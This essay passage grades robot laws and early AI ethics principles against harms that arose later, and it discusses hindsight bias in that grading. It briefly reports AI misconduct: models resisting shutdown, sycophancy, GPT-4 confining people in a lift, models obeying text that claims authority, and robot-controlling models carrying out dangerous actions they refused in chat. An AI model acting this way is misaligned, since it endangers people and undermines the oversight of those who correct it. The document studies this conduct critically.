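Another of his findings matters more for grading old principles. The students' ratings of how relevant each fact in the story was depended on the ending they had read. Those who thought the British had won rated the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as the most relevant, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it much lower. Anyone who knows about the lawsuits over training data can easily overrate the relevance of the Asilomar phrase "the data they generate" in the same way.

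In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat his work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

Coders may be able to partly correct for hindsight bias by grading each clause twice, once as they read it now and once as a reader in 2018 would have, and publishing both grades. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who gave estimates in hindsight put the actual outcome at 59% on average. When the researchers then asked the same people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, the average fell to 49%. If a clause gets a 3 on the first reading and a 1 on the second, most of its apparent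 foresight came from the coder's hindsight.

Researchers could run a stricter check, modeled on Fischhoff's false endings, by adding a few plausible but invented harms to the list of problems and having coders look for warnings of those too. If the coders find nearly as many warnings of the invented harms as of the real ones, the documents are vague. This would work best for obscure harms, since any coder in 2026 would already know that deepfakes are real.

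### Categories taken from the outcomes

Hindsight can also influence the choice of categories, before anyone reads a guideline. Wei and Zhou started without a fixed list of issues and drew the eight kinds from the incidents. Li and colleagues began with older lists but revised them as they read. They split faulty implementation, a single category in an earlier list of AI failures by Raji and colleagues, into hallucination, failures of common sense, and failure to comply with contextual norms. One warning about faulty implementation would have covered 94 of the 557 labels under the older list. To cover the same labels under the new list, a drafter would have needed three warnings, including one about hallucination, a term that few people outside the field would have applied to software in 2018.

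Allmendinger and colleagues used categories with the same history. They wrote their codebook before coding, but 93% of the documents behind the repository's 24 risk types appeared after 2020, so the categories may well fit recent events better than they fit a document from 2017.

Using only categories from before 2018 would cause the opposite problem, because they might not cover something new, such as the machine-written stories that swamped magazine editors. A reasonable compromise is to score each document with both an old list of categories and a recent one. If a document does well on only one, its score mostly reflects the choice of list.

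### Counting the same thing twice

Both guidelines and incidents can be double-counted. The incident databases overlap, so adding them together counts famous incidents two or three times. Merging the records is also difficult because organisations define and categorise incidents inconsistently, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reports. Allmendinger and colleagues treated a harmful event and the lawsuits that followed it as one incident, but another team might have counted the lawsuits separately.

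Copied warnings are just as big a problem. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers describe in model cards, the short documents published alongside AI models, with researchers' lists of risks and with the AIID. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks that developers mentioned, 17% of those on researchers' lists and 22% of the incidents. However, 96% of the risk sections in the model cards were exact copies of others, and Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates in this comparison to capture how often developers mentioned each risk. The 4% may therefore largely reflect a few texts that thousands of people pasted, which weakens it as evidence that developers had a blind spot. The model cards also run to July 2024 and the incidents start years earlier, so the comparison can show what developers paid attention to but not what they foresaw.

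The databases often list an incident under the day it was reported rather than the day the harm began. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the harm had typically begun about four months before the report. If they had used the reporting date throughout, they would have credited companies with foreseeing 106 incidents that had already started. An error of a few months matters for UNESCO's Recommendation, which came out a year before ChatGPT, though not for Asimov's laws.

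Pooling the documents makes it easy to overstate their foresight. If each of 84 guidelines had an independent 5% chance of mentioning some harm by accident, the chance that at least one mentioned it would be 1 − 0.95⁸⁴, or about 99%. Because almost any harm will appear in at least one document, each document should be scored separately, and any claim about "the guidelines" should include the number that contained the warning.

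## How robot laws fared

Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are only about sixty words long and have a lead time of eighty years, the longest of any principle set. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to stand by while they come to harm. The Second requires it to obey people's orders unless that would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. In his 1980s novels, Asimov put a Zeroth Law above all three, which protects humanity as a whole the way the First Law protects a person.

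Asimov's First Law scores a 2 as a forecast of machines that injure people, and little for anything else. "Harm" could also cover fraud, flattery or heartbreak, but the word is as vague as "human dignity". Asimov's stories are better evidence of what he foresaw, because most of their plots are about the laws going wrong.

### How the laws fail in the stories

In "Runaround", two laws conflict. Two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch a material they need to survive. The order draws Speedy toward the material, but the Third Law drives it back from the danger there, so it runs in circles. One of the men finally puts himself in danger, and the First Law overrides the other two.

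In other stories, the problem is deciding what counts as harm. The mind-reading robot in "Liar!" (1941) treats hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everybody what they want to hear. In "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rescuing people from radiation too weak to hurt them, so the engineers delete the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction. A modified robot could then drop a heavy weight above somebody, knowing that it could catch the weight, and then let it fall. Robots can also cause harm because they lack information. The murderer in *The Naked Sun* (1957) divides the crime into steps that look harmless to the robots performing them. The Zeroth Law is no easier to apply. In *Foundation and Earth*, the robot Daneel admits that he can judge an injury to a person but could never decide in practice what injures humanity.

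The robot in "Liar!" comes closest to a known fault of language models. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the models' human-like behaviours. The story would get a 3 for this, although Asimov had the cause only half right. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Asimov also wrote dozens of robot stories, so one of them could have matched a later fault by chance.

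### Putting the laws in a prompt

For decades, engineers' main objection to the laws was practical. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists said in 2009 they could not build the laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models removed that obstacle. Anyone can now paste the laws into a prompt, as this Google DeepMind team did.

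Researchers described situations to the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, such as a robot about to crush rubbish beside a curious child, and asked whether the proposed action broke the laws. The model's answers matched people's judgements 85.1% of the time, compared with 83.6% without any laws. That small gain is doubtful because, without laws, the researchers had to ask the vaguer question of whether the action was undesirable. On questions based on hospital injury reports, the laws lowered Gemini's agreement with people from 89.7% to 87.6% and raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%.

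Sermanet's team also tried to repair the laws. A robot surgeon that took the First Law literally might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because it meant cutting the patient, so a language model amended the law to allow for minimising harm. But after ten rounds of such amendments, agreement had fallen to 81.5%. In a harder test, the researchers told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the laws. Asimov's wording then scored 65.1% and the much-amended version 54.0%. A rule about minimising harm probably relies more on the model's own idea of harm, which is a weakness when somebody has tampered with that idea.

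The laws did better on dilemmas taken from science fiction. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) reports that the model agreed with people's judgements 91.0% of the time with the laws and 79.4% without them, though the question differed between the two conditions in the same way as before. The fictional machines' own decisions matched people's judgements only 21.2% of the time. The most common reason for a bad decision in the fiction was a misread instruction, and the researchers conclude that this plot no longer fits modern AI. That conclusion seems premature, because only three people labelled the answers, the percentages count only answers on which all three agreed, and the model chose between written options without having to carry them out.

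The exact wording of the laws may hardly matter. Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, trained a small language model to cheat at programming tasks, which tends to make models behave badly in other ways too. During training, the model also checked its own answers against an ethical question, and the answers that failed became examples of what to avoid. This kept its behaviour from getting worse. Kolář based the question in turn on the Three Laws, the Three Laws plus the Zeroth Law, what Jesus would do, and what a reasonable, law-abiding person would do. The choice made a negligible difference, which suggests that the model already had a working idea of ethics from its earlier training and only needed a reminder to use it.

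A model can also follow the laws and cause the kind of trouble Asimov described. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which GPT-4 ran an imaginary lift under the Three Laws, in a city locked down because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know about the lockdown asked for the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it let the couple out, reasoning that holding them any longer might do more harm than good. GPT-4 had detained people to comply with the law against letting humans come to harm through inaction, much as the robots in "Little Lost Robot" made unwanted rescues under the same law.

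### Whose orders?

The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings but doesn't specify which ones. A language model may get instructions from the company that trained it, a business that built an app on it, the user, and a web page it has just opened. AI companies therefore rank these sources. For example, OpenAI's published rules for its models put the app's developer above the user.

Models follow such rankings unevenly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions. The models followed the higher-ranked instruction in 32.9% to 97.8% of tests, depending on the configuration. On average, they followed the system's instructions over a user's 84.6% of the time, but followed the user's request over text returned by a tool only 69.6% of the time.

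Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested a scheme closer to Asimov's in *Position, Role or Label?*. They numbered instructions from 1 to 6 and told 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that lower numbers took priority. The smallest model followed the ranking about 51% of the time, and one with 27 billion parameters about 94%. None of the 14 followed even a two-level ranking in at least 95% of its replies. When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message without numbers, the models usually followed the first. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports that models readily comply with text that claims authority or expertise, but that formal rank affects them much less.

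Asimov predicted the conflict between orders better than its symptoms. In his story "Runaround", the robot Speedy runs in circles, and its confusion is obvious to anyone who sees it. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the models picked an instruction and carried on. Fewer than 3% of their replies flagged a conflict or hedged, judging by keywords.

The Third Law has fared worst. Asimov thought engineers would have to build in self-protection, but according to *When AI Says It Feels*, advanced language models tend to avoid being shut down even without such a law. The usual explanation is that a model cannot finish its task after someone switches it off. Asimov's ranking would at least have handled this correctly, since it puts an order to shut down above a robot's survival.

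### The laws and a real arm

Language models can now control robots, so researchers can test the conflict between obedience and safety almost as Asimov imagined it. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on dangerous instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner, without giving them Asimov's laws. The models refused 73% of the time when asked in text how to do these things. Refusals fell to 19% when the models commanded a simulated robot from camera images, and six of the models refused 18% of 612 trials on a real robot.

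Some models failed to recognise the object, while others recognised it but missed the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on bottles of bleach and ammonia in 21 trials and still tried to mix them in 18 of those trials. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified a doll and stabbed it anyway, although it had refused every time in text. This was not typical, since *Inspect Robots* (2026) found that four of six models refused the doll task in most trials.

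*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used innocent orders in dangerous scenes, such as clearing a knife off a board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. If a model declined, a simulated operator pushed back up to three times. The six models acted unsafely in 14% of cases when they only gave advice in a chat and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model had mentioned the hazard first. The whole increase came from the three open-weight models. Sun and colleagues, however, tested only closed models, and all of them refused less once they had a robot. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so differences in the tasks or controls probably explain much of the disagreement.

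Both studies weaken the reassuring results from the DeepMind tests. A model can correctly judge that an action breaks the First Law and still perform it, and some models get the judgment itself wrong. Lindahl (2025) describes a study in which several models called it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, the researchers based their harmful tasks on earlier research and on FBI reports about abuse through technology, such as stalking.

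### The British principles

In September 2010 two British research councils invited a group of experts to a retreat on robot ethics. *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists* (Pangloss, 2010), a participant's blog post from that week, lists people from robotics, industry, the arts, journalism, psychology and law. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) later reprinted the group's five rules with their original commentary. The group rejected Asimov's laws because a robot cannot know every way a person might come to harm, and because even people get confused about what instructions mean. More fundamentally, they saw robots as tools and thought rules should bind those who design, sell and use them, rather than the robots themselves.

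| Rule, in brief | Later problem | Grade | Usable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No robots designed mainly as weapons, except for national security | People using AI to hurt others | 2 | Yes |
| 2. Humans are responsible, and robots should comply with the law, including on privacy | Loss of privacy | 3 | Yes |
| 3. Robots are products and should be safe and secure | Outsiders taking control | 2 | No |
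| 4. No deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users | Emotional dependence | 3 | Yes |
| 5. Somebody is legally responsible for each robot | Harm that nobody answers for | 2 | No |

These grades cover the commentary as well as the rules, which makes a large difference. Rule 2 gets a 3 because its commentary gives the example of a care robot that records a vulnerable person around the clock and sends the data to a hospital. The same rule would get a 1 if graded only on the use of people's writing and pictures to train models. In the commentary on rule 1, the group conceded that a creative user could turn almost any robot to violence, but it did not mention fraud or faked images. Rule 3 covers hacking, but it relies on tests and standards that the industry had not yet written. For rule 5, the group suggested a public register like the one for cars but did not decide who should keep it.

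The principles' overall score depends heavily on how a coder reads them. Li and colleagues sorted the failures behind incidents with generative AI into 14 kinds. A generous coder could find four of these in the British text: malicious use, problematic data collection, undisclosed use and weakness against adversarial prompts. These four account for 383 of the 557 labels, or 69%, which gives a skill score of 0.56. A strict coder would accept only weakness against adversarial prompts, objecting that a rule about violence doesn't cover fraud, that a care robot's recordings are not training data, and that a rule about a robot's "machine nature" doesn't cover an essay that a student secretly generated. That leaves 19 labels and a skill score of −0.04, slightly worse than picking at random.

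### Rule 4 and the companion chatbot

Emotional dependence is a clearer case. In its commentary on rule 4, the group wrote that a robot toy could comfort people who are unable to keep a pet. Once a user had become attached, however, the manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs or desires and charge the family for them. Twelve years before ChatGPT, the group had described how a company could exploit a user's attachment to a product that only appears to have feelings. A coder in 2010 would have given this a 3 as well, because the commentary describes the mechanism explicitly.

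It had precedents, however. Tamagotchis, the electronic pets that children had to feed and clean up after, had gone on sale in 1996. The demand that machines identify themselves had appeared in a 1974 novel by the Bulgarian writer Lyuben Dilov. He added a fourth law to Asimov's three, requiring a robot always to make clear that it is a robot, because designers had been making robots too human.

The British group was less successful with the details. They worried about money, whereas the most serious reports about companion chatbots concern suicide and delusions, which their text did not anticipate. They pictured a manufacturer who deceives on purpose, but a language model gets much of its human manner from its training text. Their remedy was to let people "lift the curtain" and find out what the robot is. That would help someone who mistakes a machine for a person much more than it would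 help a user who loves a companion they know is software.

The rule's two official wordings also differ. The semi-legal version prohibits deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users and requires transparency. The public version prohibits exploiting such users through "the illusion of emotions and intent", which is closer to the chatbot problem, but it omits the transparency requirement. Boden and colleagues admit that this rule was the hardest to phrase.

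### Critics and replacements

Much of the later criticism concerned rule 4. A World Economic Forum commentary (2016) called it the most interesting of the five and asked whether people should trust robots at all. *Vulnerable users* (2017) questioned whether the rule is correct about the nature of robots and people's relationships with them. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) called it a step in the right direction that needs more detail, since researchers disagree about what counts as deception by a robot. If a cuddly robotic seal deceives its owner, so does a teddy bear, and the rule is hard to enforce if it cannot distinguish between them.

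A British AI society held a workshop in 2016 to reassess the five principles. One proposal was to separate their ethical duties from their legal ones. University of Oxford's *Principles of Robotics* concluded more broadly that keeping a code open to debate may matter more than getting it right. The original group had called the principles a "living document", yet Boden and colleagues republished them in 2017 with only minor corrections to the language. By then, a British standard for robot design had incorporated them.

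Other critics had tried to replace Asimov's laws directly. In two articles published in 1993 and 1994, Roger Clarke, an Australian information-systems researcher, concluded that Asimov's stories disprove their own premise that a set of rules can reliably control a robot. He still drafted a longer list to show what a fuller set would need, including duties towards other robots and a ban on helping to build any robot not bound by the laws.

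In 2009 the American engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of "responsible robotics". The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the combined system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards. The second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. The third gives a robot enough independence to protect itself, as long as it can hand control back smoothly. The second law deserves more credit than it usually gets, because it replaces obedience to everyone with obedience according to role, which is roughly what developers now try to teach language models. It scores 2 on conflicting instructions. Asimov's Second Law scores only 1, because it ranks orders below safety but doesn't rank one person's orders against another's.

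### Three other charters

The EURON Roboethics Roadmap of 2006 surveyed problems by type of robot and, by design, set no rules. It covered roughly the next ten years and excluded machines with minds of their own. It listed attachment and confusion between the real and the artificial among the psychological risks of humanoid robots, which earns it a score of 2 on dependence.

South Korea's government announced in 2007 that it would write a Robot Ethics Charter to stop people from abusing robots and robots from harming people. An official told reporters that some people might treat androids as their wives and that others might get addicted to them, just as some internet users had become addicted to the web. The remark would also score a 2, but it was a comment on a plan and not part of a published charter.

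The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 asked the European Commission for civil-law rules on robots. It treated Asimov's laws as duties for designers, producers and operators because the laws could not be converted into machine code, which stopped being true within a few years. The resolution is best known for suggesting a legal status for robots as "electronic persons", but it also warned that children, old people and people with disabilities might form emotional bonds with robots, and that these could have serious effects. This warning also scores 2. People in several countries thus repeatedly predicted attachment to robots over more than a decade, although they had probably read some of the same books.

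### What came of imagining a robot

Robot laws mostly treated harm as physical injury, because a robot has a body, and focused on people in the room, because it stands in one place. In the incidents that Li and colleagues studied, the most common harms were of the kind that includes impersonation, and most victims had never used the system or been near it. Robots also have owners, as cars do, and a car register works because each car has one keeper and one number plate. A language model runs in many copies at once, and if its weights are public, strangers can download and change it without telling anyone. The off-switch that the British commentary recommends would stop one machine while other copies kept running.

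Imagining robots also helped people writing robot laws see issues that others missed. Most people drafting AI principles in 2018 had in mind software that sorts job applicants or finds tumours. Users don't give such software contradictory orders or become attached to it. Robots in fiction take orders, talk and live with families, so questions about obedience, lying and affection came up naturally. In these respects a chatbot resembles Asimov's robots more than it resembles the systems most AI committees were discussing at the time.

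The British group was also right to insist that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". They allowed for robots that learn, for users who make robots do things no designer foresaw, and for designers and users who share the blame. But they expected the injured person to start from a name in a register, and a chatbot may have several companies behind it, each of which can blame the others.

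## How the general AI principles fared, problem by problem

Committees that wrote principles for AI in general had to cover a wider subject than robot laws did, usually in less space. Six of their texts make a reasonable test: the Asilomar principles of 2017; the OpenAI Charter, Google's principles and the Montréal Declaration, all from 2018; and the Beijing AI Principles and the OECD's Recommendation, both from 2019. They came from a non-profit, two AI developers, a university that consulted the public, a Chinese research institute and an organisation of governments. All six predate the release of ChatGPT by more than three years.

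This section judges the principles by their original wording. The OECD has since amended its principles, so the version used here is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) as ministers adopted it that May. The expert group behind it last met in February 2019, the month OpenAI released GPT-2, and had little chance to learn from that model. The OpenAI Charter was "recently published" when Clark (2018) attached it to testimony before the US House of Representatives in April 2018. OpenAI's website still describes the Charter as a strategy refined "over the past two years", which fits an organisation founded at the end of 2015 and suggests that nobody has updated the text. A printed copy of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) gives a release date of 28 May 2019, while the online *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*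 (2019) gives 25 May, but the difference doesn't affect the assessment here.

### Eleven problems

All eleven problems in the test had become real by 2026. This selection puts drafters who worried about other things at a disadvantage. OpenAI's drafters wrote mostly about a race towards artificial general intelligence, so a list of harms that people have already reported includes few problems their principles could have addressed.

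The best evidence on three of the problems comes from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 public reports of AI harming people under 18 or plausibly putting them at risk. The OECD's monitor supplied 86% of the reports, and most or all of the rest came from the AIAAIC repository and the AIID. Two researchers coded each incident by hand for the harm to the child, any wider harm to the public, and the failure that most directly led to the harm. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement before discussion was 0.73 (Krippendorff's alpha) for the kind of harm and 0.67 for the failure. The researchers treat every finding about failures as provisional.

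Sexualised depiction was the most common specific harm to children, with 316 incidents. In 2023, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then circulated in group chats. Another 79 incidents involved addiction or compulsive use, and 69 involved self-harm. In one case from 2024, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after a months-long relationship with a chatbot character. The study also covers recommendation feeds, so not all of these children were talking to a chatbot. Loss of privacy or of control over personal information was the main harm in 75 incidents.

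The evidence for the other eight problems comes from separate places:

- Discriminatory output. King's College London reported in 2025 that popular language models discriminated when researchers tested them as controllers for robots. One model proposed that a robot show disgust on its face towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.
- Fabricated statements. Invented or wrong legal citations account for at least nine of the AIID's additions from May to July 2026.
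- Fraud with synthetic media. As the MIT AI Risk Initiative found, most malicious incidents are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, and by 2025 about half of all reports involved generated video, voices or images.
- Copyrighted work used in training. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on books was lawful in itself, so the settlement concerned how the company got its copies.
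- AI-assisted cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded.
- Hidden labour and energy costs. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity the year before. That figure covers the energy and leaves out the labour.
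- Floods of machine-made submissions. Li and colleagues recorded magazines that stopped taking submissions because of machine-written stories.
- Models that evade oversight. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reported that advanced language models tend to avoid being shut down, though nobody designed them to protect themselves.

### The grades

The grades below are this reference's own, and no second coder has checked them. Each is based on the best single clause in the document, read as far as possible as someone at the time would have read it. General promises to do good or to harm nobody get no credit, because they would match all eleven problems equally well. A named value such as dignity or reliability gets a 1 if the problem is an obvious breach of it. The bare word "misuse", or a similar phrase, also gets a 1, but only for problems that someone causes deliberately.

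| Problem | Asilomar | OpenAI | Google | Montréal | Beijing | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory output | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Scraped or leaked personal data | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Fabricated statements | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sexual imagery and impersonation without consent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Fraud with synthetic media | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Copyrighted work used in training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
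| Emotional dependence and self-harm | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden labour and energy costs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Floods of machine-made submissions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models that evade oversight | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Just over half of the 66 grades are 1s. Only 16 are higher, and the Montréal drafters earned seven of those. Seven of the other nine concern discrimination or personal data.

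The other two scores, 2s for the OECD on cyberattack and Asilomar on evading oversight, are open to dispute. If a stricter coder lowered them, the five groups outside Montréal would be credited with naming only two harms on the list, discrimination and the loss of personal data.

### Bias and personal data

On discrimination, Google's warning that datasets can reinforce unfair bias earned a 3. So did a less obvious OECD clause, which asked governments to invest in "open datasets that are representative" so that research could be free of inappropriate bias. That advice makes sense only if unrepresentative data cause bias, which is a claim about how the harm arises. A strict coder could treat the clause as spending advice and give the OECD a 2, because another clause simply lists bias among the risks of AI. The Beijing principles earned a 2 for "reducing possible discrimination and biases".

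None of the 23 Asilomar principles is about bias. The word "fair" appears once, in a question about updating legal systems. The principles still score a 1 on bias because they call for AI that respects human rights.

Predicting bias didn't take much foresight. Racial discrimination was the second most common issue in the incidents that Wei and Zhou sorted, and many of those incidents happened before 2017. The explanation that systems pick up prejudices from their data deserves credit for how well it lasted. Google's drafters had in mind programs that rank or classify people, but the explanation also applies to models that learn from web text. It still held after foundation models arrived, while most of what drafters wrote about explaining decisions needed rethinking.

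Personal data is the only problem on which five of the six groups named the harm, but their remedies have aged less well. Google promised "opportunity for notice and consent", which works when a company collects data from its own customers and can show them a form. A developer that trains a model on a crawl of the web has no direct contact with most of the people whose details are in it. The Beijing AI Principles called for ways to revoke data when something unexpected happened. That is much harder with a trained model than with a database, where an engineer can delete a row.

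The Montréal Declaration gets a 3 here, but a coder who ignored its glossary would give it a 2. It requires "data acquisition and archiving systems" to keep data confidential, and the glossary explains that such data is "eventually used to train AI systems". Together, the clause and the definition cover the whole path from collection to training.

### What Montréal got right

The best clause in any of the six documents is in the Montréal section on privacy. It forbids using AI to copy or change somebody's "appearance, voice, or other individual characteristics" in order to ruin a reputation or manipulate others. This describes both the fake nudes in Almendralejo and the use of a cloned voice to ask an accountant for a bank transfer, and the clause scores 3 on both problems.

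The 3 on sexual imagery seems right despite two objections, because the clause identifies the technique and the kind of victim, and sexual images are an obvious way to damage someone's reputation. The first objection is that the drafters never mentioned sex. The second is that they prohibited imitation only when somebody intends to ruin a reputation or manipulate people, and a teenager who makes fake nudes of a classmate and keeps them to himself arguably intends neither.

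The Montréal drafters already had an example of the technique. In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user had begun posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses, under the name "deepfakes", and reporters covered it widely in the months when the Montréal organisers were holding their workshops. That makes the clause less impressive as a prediction, and the vagueness of the other lists harder to excuse. Google, the Beijing Academy and the OECD all published after the first deepfakes, but their closest wording was "abusive applications", "misuse and abuse" and "foreseeable use or misuse".

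On hidden costs, the Montréal drafters asked for acceptable working conditions "from natural resources extraction to recycling, and including data processing". They also wanted data centres to aim for the greatest possible energy efficiency. The document scores 3 because these two clauses cover mining, data labelling and energy use. Hagendorff gave it no mark for this theme, presumably because he counted only themes that drafters discussed for a paragraph or more. The Beijing and OECD drafters wrote about protecting nature in general terms, and the Asilomar drafters wrote only that AI's economic benefits should be shared broadly, so these three documents score 1 each.

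The Montréal Declaration's clause on dependence keeps its score of 3, but another of its clauses may be more useful. The Montréal Declaration also says that AI systems should offer people the option to disconnect "at regular intervals, without encouraging people to stay connected". Anyone can test whether a companion app does this by using it for an evening and then trying to leave.

The clause also suits the way the harm happens, because a duty to offer regular breaks applies to the whole conversation. Jiao and colleagues point out that companies usually test chatbots one reply at a time. A companion can pass every such test and still draw a child into dependence over several weeks, because no single message breaks a rule. However, none of the six groups mentioned suicide or self-harm, so even Montréal's 3 applies to only half of the problem.

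The Beijing AI Principles were harder to grade on dependence. They call for education to help people adapt to AI "in psychological, emotional and technical aspects". "Emotional" is an unusual word in a list of this kind and might refer to attachment to AI, but it might equally refer to the distress of losing a job to a machine. The clause doesn't indicate which meaning was intended, so it gets a 1.

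### Where the drafters named only a value

All the groups except OpenAI's asked for AI to be accurate, reliable, robust or honest, but none of them described a machine that makes things up. Google came close in one respect, promising in the first of its seven principles to use AI to make "high-quality and accurate information" available. But Google's main business in 2018 was a search engine, and the promise reads like a description of one. It suggests a risk that AI might fail to find good information somebody has already written, not that a chatbot might invent a court ruling.

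"Reliability", the word used in the Beijing principles, fits badly for another reason. A tumour detector that misses tumours is unreliable because its purpose is to find them. A language model learns to produce likely text, and a false sentence can be very likely. Its developers could have read every one of these clauses and concluded that their system was working.

Attacks using AI later caused trouble, but the principles usually treated AI as the target of attacks or a defense against them. The Future of Life Institute list includes the question of how AI systems can avoid "getting hacked", which makes AI the target. Google's principles name cybersecurity as an area where the company would keep working with governments and the military, which makes AI a defender. The OECD principles get a 2 because they list "privacy, digital security, safety and bias" as risks related to AI systems, which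 could cover attacks using AI as well as attacks on it. A coder who thinks the phrase covers only attacks on AI should give a 1.

Montréal's score of 2 on cyberattack is also generous. The Montréal Declaration holds people responsible if they "authorize AIS to commit a crime or an offense" (AIS means AI systems). This fits a hacker who sets an AI agent on a company's network, although the clause doesn't mention computers. The declaration also calls it prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm when its misuse would probably endanger public safety. Developers still argue about such restrictions whenever one of them releases a model for anyone to download. Other clauses in the declaration favor openness, calling for AI research to remain open to all and for more algorithms to be shared.

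The Asilomar AI Principles scored highest on models that evade oversight. They called for highly autonomous systems to be designed so that their "goals and behaviors" would match human values. This earns a 2 because it names the harm, a capable system whose goals differ from what people want. A 3 would have required describing how such a system might get around its supervisors, for instance by behaving differently when it appeared to be under observation. The other sets of principles called for human control or something close to it. The Beijing AI Principles also called for research into the potential risks of superintelligence, without suggesting what those might be.

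The OpenAI Charter is harder to score. It warns that AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". This properly describes a mechanism, and it would earn a 3 if the problem were "companies cut corners on safety". But it explains why precautions might be missing without saying what they are for. The Charter gets a 1 on evading oversight, for mentioning "value-aligned" projects.

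That leaves the drafters at OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, with four 1s and seven 0s, the worst record of the six. The eleven problems partly explain this, as does the Charter's length of a few hundred words. The drafters were also thinking about a system that "outperform[s] humans at most economically valuable work". They wrote that they expected AI to affect society before it reached that level, but they didn't say how. They correctly predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce how much research OpenAI published.

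### Training data and the magazine editors

Nobody foresaw anything close to the later dispute over copyrighted work. The OECD's drafters listed intellectual property in their preamble among the areas of existing law that "already have relevance to AI". That scores a 1, and it is at least the right area of law. The Asilomar phrase about people controlling "the data they generate" also scores a 1.

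The Montréal text says society should recognise the digital activity of users as "labor that contributes to the functioning of algorithms and creates value". Illustrators who found their drawings in a training set have since made almost exactly this argument. But a reader in 2018 would have thought of the unpaid clicks, tags and ratings that improved search results and photo software. Someone grading with the lawsuits in mind could justify a 2, but the grade here is a 1 because the drafters wrote about users and gave no sign of thinking about authors.

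The Beijing AI Principles call for informed consent, which is central to the artists' case. But the requirement appears under the heading "Use" and covers consent to the effects of a finished system. The artists object to training, which happens earlier, so the principles score 0 on this problem.

Floods of machine-made submissions are the only problem that none of the principles addressed at all. Google's principles came closest, because they listed "scale" among the things to weigh before making a technology available. But this meant the scale of harmful or abusive uses, and a person who sends one machine-written story to a magazine hasn't abused anything. The harm appears only when thousands of people do it in the same month, so applying a principle about responsible use to each person separately would not reveal it.

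The drafters do not deserve much blame for this, since the literature that Li and colleagues reviewed before studying their incidents did not mention the harm either. Some incident data still does not show the problem. Jiao and colleagues had a category for it in their coding scheme but assigned it to none of their 1,331 incidents, as one might expect with children.

### Did the long documents do better?

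If short lists of principles missed problems for lack of room, longer documents should have caught them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) has more than 16,000 words, and the first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) has more than 108,000.

Length did help on emotional attachment. The European experts warned that constant exposure to social machines could affect people's relationships and attachments, and that their social skills might deteriorate. Their checklist has developers check whether a system encourages people to become attached to it and whether it makes clear that its social behaviour is simulated. This earns a 3, and the checklist gives developers something definite to do.

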